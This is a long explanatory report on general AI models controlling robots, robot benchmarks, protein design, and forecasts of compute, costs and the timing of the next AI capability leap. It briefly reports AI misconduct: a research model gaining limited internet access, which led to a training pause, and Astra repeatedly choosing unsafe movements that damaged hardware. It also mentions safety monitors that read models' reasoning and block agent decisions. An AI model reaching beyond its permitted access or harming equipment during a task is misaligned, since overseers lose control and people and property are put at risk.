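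A model of Astra's size also won't fit on a robot's own computer, so the robot has to send its pictures to a data centre and stops getting instructions if the connection fails. This is a hardware limit that would also apply to a very large model trained only on video.

The harness affects cost even more than it affects speed. A model normally rereads the whole conversation each time it chooses an action. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth turn involves reading 200,000, and all 100 turns together come to

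2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total number of tokens. Providers charge less for text the model has already read, but the bill is still large. Galbot's team used an average of 22.6 million tokens per RoboDojo attempt when Astra controlled the arms directly, and 12.5 million when it worked with π0.5, a specialised model.

Nvidia compared two harnesses with the same model, Astra. When Astra chose movements directly, it succeeded 66.3% of the time, and each success cost $1.96. When it worked as an agent in a continuing coding session, it succeeded 74.8% of the time, but each success cost $36.40. Over 100 attempts, the second method would give 8.5 more successes and cost about $2,600 more. That is roughly $300 for each extra success, which is more than most robot tasks are worth.

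### Precision, grip and touch

Models have difficulty working out which coordinate is right, though they can write one to a tenth of a millimetre as easily as a whole number. Several experiments suggest that better tools would help. Berman and colleagues gave models a cursor they could move over the gripper camera's picture to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Full depth maps, which contain much of the same information, made little difference.

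They also replaced the pictures with detailed written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models evidently got information from the pictures that the descriptions left out. This supports the view that language omits some physical detail, but it also shows why that argument is weaker against models that can see.

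*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra did worse when it had to specify joint angles than when it specified where the gripper should go. This is probably the clearest limit that comes from working in text, since people describe actions by where the hand should end up and rarely write about joint angles.

Repeated attempts can make up for much imprecision. The same study allowed Astra up to ten times the usual number of steps on RoboDojo and let it study the training demonstrations beforehand. Success roughly tripled with the extra steps and reached 81.9%, and the tasks that require precision improved most. A failed grasp in simulation only wastes time, but real robots wear out, spill things and break what they are holding, and the study found that extra steps improved Astra's success less readily there. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own tests on real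 hardware after Astra repeatedly chose unsafe movements and damaged equipment.

Many robots' lack of a sense of touch can't fully explain why they drop dishes. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes robots at Physical Intelligence that insert keys and spread peanut butter without force sensors. They learned from video of people operating the robot through the same task hundreds of times. The models that Berman and colleagues tested received readings from the gripper's force sensors and still almost always failed.

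Practice therefore seems to matter more than the sensor. Astra's use of fingers is consistent with this. Galbot's team found that it struggled to coordinate finger contacts when handling an object within a robot hand. On DexJoCo, a test of skilled hand use, it reached 87.3% after it had studied demonstrations and saved examples of the movements, with extra steps allowed. The demonstrations gave it numbers it could adapt and would not have found in ordinary text. They help much less on tasks unlike those in the recordings, and they are expensive to collect on real robots.

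### Robot models pretrained on video

In the main rival to Astra's approach, developers first train a model on a large amount of video to predict how a scene will change, then train it on robot recordings so that it also outputs movements. Video is appealing because it records much of what text leaves out. Zhang and colleagues call these models world action models and describe two designs. DreamZero generates future video and movements together, while Cosmos Policy represents both in one shared internal form.

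Models pretrained on video lead PhAIL, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but have done less well on some other tests. On RoboDojo, the world action model OpenWAM-α averaged 11.9%, about half of Astra's score. In Nvidia's test, a model from its own Cosmos family succeeded 36.8% of the time. One likely reason for the weaker results is that both simulations reward understanding the instruction and allow plenty of time to think, whereas PhAIL measures how many tasks a real robot finishes per minute.

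Some researchers want to keep the step-by-step prediction of a language model but replace the words. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that natural language is often too coarse to describe how a physical scene changes. Its first network learns its own vocabulary of about 25,000 symbols and compresses a 33-frame video clip into 256 of them. A second network, which started as an ordinary language and image model, learns to predict the symbols from the first frame and a description of the intended action. A video generator then turns the predicted symbols back into pictures.

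PhiZero scored 41.2 on a test of whether generated video matches what physically happens, compared with 26.5 for OpenAI's Sora 2. Better predictions alone do not make a robot skilful, but the design shows that a system can use both text and video, since the second network still relies on what it learned from words and pictures to understand the request.

### Whether general models will replace specialised ones

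In November, OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group, according to UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team*, which cites Fortune. At the start of the year, the company had thought that video models such as Sora were the best basis for robots. It says it changed its mind because Astra and other general models could be applied to robots directly. OpenAI was also cutting costs after a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in one quarter, so saving money may have been part of the reason. It still plans to show a humanoid robot in 2027.

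Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could quite possibly do both the reasoning and the movement well. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, disagrees, because Astra is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too big to run on a robot.

Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University reads OpenAI's decision as a sign that the company no longer considers robotics a special problem, but he still sees a need for small models on the robot itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica porque sus modelos generales ya pueden* (2026). Russ Tedrake of MIT and Walden Robotics says robotics companies have another advantage because their machines already work in factories and collect data there. Pete Florence of the start-up Generalist thinks it is unclear whether any current model will dominate in the long run. Tedrake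 and Florence run companies that would lose if general models took over.

Florence's own model shows why the question is open. In August, Generalist asked GEN-1.5 to put a block into a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, and the model removed the paper without being told to. That kind of common sense was supposed to be the strength of large language models. A day later, Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5 could do the same task, but it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for GEN-1.5.

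For now, general and specialised models are often most useful together. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra did better when it could review and correct the movements that π0.5 proposed. But Berman and colleagues found that every general model they tested as a supervisor made MolmoAct worse at familiar tasks by overruling it too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never do alone, the best supervisors sometimes succeeded. A general model is therefore most likely to be worth using when something unexpected happens, if it can leave the specialised model alone the rest of the time.

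General models can also train the specialised ones. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, a project in which coding agents ran experiments on eight real two-armed robots. The agents wrote their own checks for success, changed the training code and shared what worked. They reached up to 99% success on tasks such as sorting pins and cutting a cable tie. Using eight agents instead of one cut the time needed to master pushing a T-shaped block from about five hours to two. All three coding agents compared on that task solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robots.

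This arrangement avoids most of the limits described above. The general model can take minutes to think because it is writing code, and the resulting small model moves the arm quickly and with little compute. The arrangement works best where camera images show whether the attempt succeeded, much as reinforcement learning on code depends on automatic tests.

### Why robot benchmarks are hard to trust

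Astra's first place on RoboDojo depended on the "open" category, which tests understanding of instructions and is one of five categories averaged to give the overall score. Astra averaged 31% in this category, while no specialised model in the top ten exceeded 5%. Without it, Astra would average 20.4% and the specialised model DM0.5 would lead with 23.7%. RoboDojo now lists agents such as Astra separately from specialised models.

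Scores depend on the test conditions as well as the tasks. Astra scored 22.5% on RoboDojo in one study and 81.9% in another, mainly because the second allowed it more steps and let it prepare from demonstrations. The effect of demonstrations also depends on how a model receives them. Zhang and colleagues found that giving Astra a single example lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%, and to 12.9% when the example was in text. They also gave Astra a written description of each task and its scoring, which the specialised models did not receive.

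Testing on real robots avoids the errors of simulated physics, but it is slow because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt and machines overheat or break. According to another article from Understanding Robots, the start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half and six robots for just 160 trials. Results from small samples also depend heavily on chance. A robot that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so Robocurve's perfect score with the bottles does not show that the new controls are perfectly reliable.

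A robot's success at one task is also weak evidence that it can do others. In August, a robot at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing beat the human world record for 100 metres, but the robots in that race stopped by running into a barrier, and one caught fire. Companies often train a robot for one narrow job. This makes commercial sense, but the robot's score on that job is then a poor measure of its general ability.

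Astra has so far been compared mostly with models that anyone can download. Several leading American companies have published only videos and their own reports, so outsiders can't tell how Astra compares with those companies' best models. Robotics also has no equivalent of the ECI or the time horizon, so it is impossible to say whether robots' progress is following a trend or outpacing one.

### Physical work through people and instruments

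A model that can't handle objects can still do useful physical work if a person or an instrument carries out what it writes. Anthropic tested this in August 2025 by having two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, try to make a commercial robot dog perform a series of tasks. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the team with access to Claude Opus 4.1 finished more tasks, and did so faster, than the team that had only the internet.

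By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could program the robot dog on its own. It worked about 20 times as fast as the best human team had with Opus 4.1's help, according to Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026), but the dog still failed to fetch the ball. Programming a robot is mostly text work, whereas getting the dog to the ball and back required the model to keep track of a changing scene.

Berman and colleagues found the same weakness when models steered this type of robot dog around an office. None could complete a lap of the corridors. Opus 4.6 detected a small rubbish bin but classed it as safely to the left, and the dog walked into it and dragged it a couple of metres. In another trial, xAI's Grok detected its target's reflection in a glass door and steered the dog towards the door until someone stopped it.

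Protein design is better suited to a model that works in text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that determines what it can bind to, so a designer with a particular target has to find a sequence that folds into the right shape. Laboratories can then make the protein and measure whether it binds.

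Specialised biology models are usually used to design proteins. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that its general-purpose models could also do this, using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News, summarising a report in Nature, puts the success rate at about 11%.

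That rate would be terrible for a kitchen robot but can be good enough in a laboratory, where researchers can test many candidates and keep the ones that work. If every design had an 11% chance of working, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time, since 1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 0.90. In practice, some targets are probably much harder than others. Specialised models also helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result does not show what GPT-6.2 could have done alone. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine, which also has to be safe and reach the right part of the body.

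In both cases, skilled people or well-equipped laboratories handled the physical part. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can help people who lack those skills, in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

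One plausible reason is that laboratory work depends on manual technique, which is hard to learn from written advice. A novice may also not notice a mistake, and so never ask the model about it. Project Fetch had a more encouraging result with beginners, but they mostly needed help with software.

The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of that time, but it can't rule out a modest one. If the participants were split equally, each group had about 76 people, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. It also gives little guidance about the models of late 2026, which are much better at reading pictures and could, for example, check a photograph of the bench for errors.

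## From 2027: what could bring, delay or stop the next leap

Larger training runs and better methods both depend on inputs that companies can't keep increasing forever. In its October 2026 update, 80,000 Hours attributes recent progress mainly to larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, more time to think and better harnesses, and argues that all four drivers will last until at least 2028. It expects shortages of chips, electricity, money or researchers to start slowing progress around 2030. A leap on the two-to-three-year schedule would arrive in 2028 or 2029, shortly before that slowdown or just as it begins.

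### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. It also estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown more slowly than that since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only while their developers take a growing share of it. They have some room to do so, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their share tripled from 25% to 75% over three years while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, their own compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but a share of 75% could not triple again.

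The largest single data centres have grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects a lull. It projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026, and it expects no much larger site until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then restore the trend in January 2028 with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. Hyperion could complete about 700 GPT-4-sized training runs in three months, ten times as many as Microsoft's Atlanta site could in late 2025. The lull need not delay larger models, because companies can link several sites and most recent models needed only a fraction of one site's capacity.

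The tighter limit is probably chip production. 80,000 Hours reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips and already uses about half of its most advanced capacity for them. Once AI chips take up all of that capacity, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. From 2029, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip output to grow by 20% a year. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by about 50% a year, compared with the recent three- to fivefold.

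The bottleneck can also move. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the scarce inputs in 2025 were fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit.

### Electricity and money

80,000 Hours calculates that at current chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase by 2030 would take it to 40% or more. The United States could build enough power plants, but permits and a shortage of skilled workers might delay construction. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model, so AI companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price. A power shortage therefore looks more likely to delay growth around 2030 than to stop it.

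Supplying power to a single site is less of a problem. In 2024, Epoch AI thought campuses of one to five gigawatts would probably be possible by 2030, and the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle already has about 1.1 gigawatts.

Money could run short earlier. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies were on course in June to invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that their investment was about to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. They would then depend on savings, borrowing or new shareholders. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget (Epoch AI). If it kept tripling that budget every year, it would spend about $1.35 trillion in 2029.

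Only very fast revenue growth could pay for that. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI developers at about $100 billion a year and says it has more than tripled each year. If that continued, revenue would reach $10 trillion around 2030. But customers will pay that much only if the models keep improving, so the forecast depends partly on the progress that the revenue is supposed to fund.

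Larger projects also take longer to finish. Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. By its estimate, this would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

### Nesov's argument for a slowdown

In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, expects training compute to grow fairly quickly until 2029 to 2031 and much more slowly after that. By the time growth slows, a leading company would have about ten gigawatts of computing power, costing around $100 billion a year, and would use half of it for training. Companies have expanded quickly mainly by spending more on each new system, and Nesov doubts that they could keep multiplying a budget of that size. Training compute would then grow little faster than the computing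 power a dollar buys, which rises about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold increase would take almost 14 years.

Nesov's more recent estimates imply that the largest feasible pretraining run will grow about fourfold a year from 2026 to 2029, then only about 1.7-fold a year until 2031. His starting point is probably too high. He puts the largest run of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 operations, whereas Jared Kaplan says most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26. If Kaplan's figure is typical of the industry, companies could keep enlarging their training runs for a while after growth in their total compute slows, by using a larger share of it.

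The argument also depends on revenue. Nesov accepts that companies earning about a trillion dollars a year could afford another large step. 80,000 Hours thinks such revenue could arrive within a few years, which would leave chip factories as the main limit. They give different causes for the slowdown but expect it at about the same time.

### Text and tasks

Text could become scarce before chips do. Villalobos and colleagues expected the supply to last until about 2028, and the earlier calculation from their figures assumed 20 tokens of text per parameter. Nesov estimates that a mixture of experts with only a small share of its parameters active at a time trains best on about 240 tokens per active parameter. An effective supply of 400 trillion tokens would then suit a model with 1.7 trillion active parameters, and training it would take

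6 × (1.7 × 10^12) × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 4 × 10^27 operations

That is a twelfth of the earlier figure, and Nesov estimates that companies will have enough chips for such a run in 2027. They could then repeat text more often or make more of the parameters active. Either would waste some compute, but a larger run would still be possible.

Reinforcement learning eases the shortage of training data because a model's successful attempts become new data. But 80,000 Hours says it now takes up most training compute, so it can no longer grow much faster than the total the way it did in 2025. It also depends on scoring the model's attempts, which is much slower outside mathematics and programming. A business strategy may take a year to succeed or fail, and more chips won't shorten that year. This limit already applies and will ease only as companies get better at judging such work early.

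### How fast methods are improving

Better methods could compensate for slower growth in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same capability. It uses the formula

C = k ln(F) + b

Here *C* is capability on the paper's own scale, *F* is training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

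e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of *k* is the weak part. The three generations give improvements of 4, 5 and 20 times a year, with a full range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. A second method, which follows the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, gives about 9 times a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Such a figure can be high because the first model to reach the capability used compute inefficiently, as Grok 3 did. MIRI also cites an older estimate of threefold a year, which covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023.

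There are reasons to prefer a lower figure for forecasting. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* stresses two past changes: the move in 2017 and 2018 to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and the correction of the scaling laws in 2022. Developers can't repeat either change. The transformer's advantage over the older design also grows with scale, so some of the measured gain in efficiency may come from larger training runs.

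Maintaining the pace also takes more and more researchers, because each discovery tends to be harder than the last. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports that staff numbers are growing 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. It forecasts no hard limit on hiring before 2033, while 80,000 Hours expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s.

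### When the next 100-fold step is due

If each generation needs 100 times more effective compute than the last, the gap formula gives ln(100) / ln(*g*) years between generations, where *g* is the yearly growth in compute multiplied by the yearly gain in efficiency. The dates below count from September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Years per generation | Next step due |
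|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 30-fold | 1.4 | early 2028 |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 12-fold | 1.9 | mid-2028 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 2.6 | spring 2029 |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 3.1 | autumn 2029 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold | 5.7 | mid-2032 |

The first row extends the trend in training runs since 2020, while the next two use slightly slower growth than that of the current chip supply. The last two use the 50% growth in compute that 80,000 Hours fears from 2029, so they are more relevant to the leap after next, unless the slowdown comes early.

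Efficiency affects the timing of the next leap at least as much as compute does, and it is much less certain. Ho and colleagues' range for efficiency growth runs from a factor of 1 (no gain) to 50 a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, the next leap would take 2.9 years at the low end of that range and ten months at the high end.

The calculation treats compute and efficiency as independent, but researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. Slower growth in compute would therefore also slow gains in efficiency. The last row shows how large this effect could be. It roughly matches the view of 80,000 Hours that progress that used to take two years could take five to seven if growth in both compute and the number of researchers slowed dramatically.

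Other omissions could make the next leap come sooner. AI is already helping with research, and Anthropic's progress sped up in 2026 without faster growth in training compute. Companies can also put more computation into each problem without training a new model. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. The 100-fold step is only a convention, so a smaller step might be enough for a leap.

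The schedule in the table also depends on an uninterrupted supply of chips. In February 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030. 80,000 Hours expects that an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories, and that new ones could restore some production within a couple of years. Developers could keep training on the chips they already had, but they would probably fall behind schedule.

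### Proposals to slow down

AI companies might also slow down on purpose. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to pace its capability gains so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the plan within hours, according to PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*.

OpenAI has already paused some training twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The pauses total 25 days, about 5% of the shortest gap in the table, so pauses this short would hardly change the date of the next leap.

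Jakub Pachocki's proposal could have a larger effect. He expects AI to help with safety research, but not fast enough for companies to safely accelerate pretraining as much as they could. OpenAI's post therefore proposes a shared limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific safety milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Developers would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

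What such a limit covers would depend on the measure used. A cap on training compute is easy to state, but one set at 10^26 operations would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A limit on log-perplexity would cover better pretraining whatever its cause, but not a purely post-training advance like o1.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes three other things Anthropic has proposed tracking: AI's share of research work, the monitoring of AI agents, and the division of compute between development and safety. Claude takes part in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research in some way but leads only about a quarter. Monitors blocked one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. In one week of July, safety work received 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development. These figures could show whether safety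 work is keeping up, but not at what point a company should stop.

### Objections to a slowdown

Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers don't use the newest models. A developer preparing to sell shares could therefore save billions on training and make more money from the models it already has. She added that a slowdown would invite regulation of cheaper open-weight and Chinese rivals.

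Those incentives are real, but they don't determine whether slowing down would make people safer. So far they also fit Anthropic's behaviour poorly, since METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Others think a slowdown would fail. Minyang Jiang of the finance company Credibly argues that companies that held back would lose ground to those that didn't, and Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California says that slowing a few leading firms would not stop progress globally. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. If a few leading companies voluntarily stopped for longer than that while everyone else carried on at the same pace, they would lose their lead. The next leap might then come a little later and from another company.

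Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, thinks developers will slow down without an agreement, because it makes economic sense to improve models only as fast as customers can absorb them. He calls the alarm about self-improving AI "a significant amount of hyperbole", though he says companies that share the alarm are obliged to slow down. His forecast is hard to reconcile with recent spending, since Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI.

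### Forecasts for 2027 and later

Pachocki writes that 2027 could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics. He also expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the rough conversion used earlier, in which ten times more effective compute lowers log-perplexity by 0.08, reaching that range from 0.76 would take six to ten times as much effective compute. At the growth rates in the first three rows of the table, this would take six to fifteen months, so OpenAI could get there during 2027. That might not bring a capability leap, since nobody knows which abilities to expect in that range.

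Ho and colleagues extrapolated the capability scores of past models in a straight line to October 2028. They forecast three more improvements by then as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. The same method would have slightly underestimated progress in the year after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

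The most aggressive forecasts assume that AI will soon speed up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

Many other forecasts are about AGI, and their definitions differ. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Legg has used the term for an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. His co-founder Demis Hassabis sets a higher bar, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and expects it within two to three years (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*,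 2026). Hassabis suggests testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Both men work for a company that sells AI, but their forecasts are specific enough to check.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an automated coder between 2027 and 2030, and AI that is better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. 80,000 Hours very roughly estimates a 40% chance that AI has transformative effects in the next few years and a 30% chance that this happens more slowly but before 2036. The remaining 30% covers longer waits and other outcomes. 80,000 Hours warns that any of these figures could easily move by 25 points.

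Ege Erdil has argued in an essay for Epoch AI that AGI is probably decades away. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks models cannot learn most jobs until they can keep learning as they work, which may require a larger breakthrough. Neither view rules out another capability leap by 2029, because a model could make a huge advance in theoretical physics and still be unable to replace an office manager who has spent years learning how a company works.

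### Whether the next leap needs physical experience

None of the forecasts for 2027 or 2028 requires a model to have a body. Pachocki's forecast is based on predicting code. Legg's and Hassabis's definitions concern cognitive abilities, and Hassabis's test could in principle be done using only old books and papers. Ho and colleagues extrapolate from benchmarks that consist mostly of written questions and computer tasks.

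Yann LeCun comes closest to saying that progress depends on physical experience, since he thinks human-like intelligence needs an approach other than language models. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within months, according to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could say fairly consistently what would happen to the object. Answering correctly is much easier than moving the table without knocking the object over, but the example shows why forecasters should be careful about naming facts that a model can't learn from text.

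More varied training data may still help with the next leap. 80,000 Hours calls perception a major bottleneck for agents and suggests training base models on more images and video. Developers can do this with existing recordings. A leap in physical skill would be harder because recordings of robots handling objects are so scarce.

Physical experience matters more in the arguments for slow progress after the next leap. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which thinking alone is of limited use even in science, because many innovations come from building and using things. AI would then need robots across much of the economy before it could speed up research very far. In another scenario, models need years of data from real workplaces and laboratories to learn many important tasks. 80,000 Hours thinks people could eventually overcome most such obstacles, but that the obstacles might delay AGI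 until the late 2030s.
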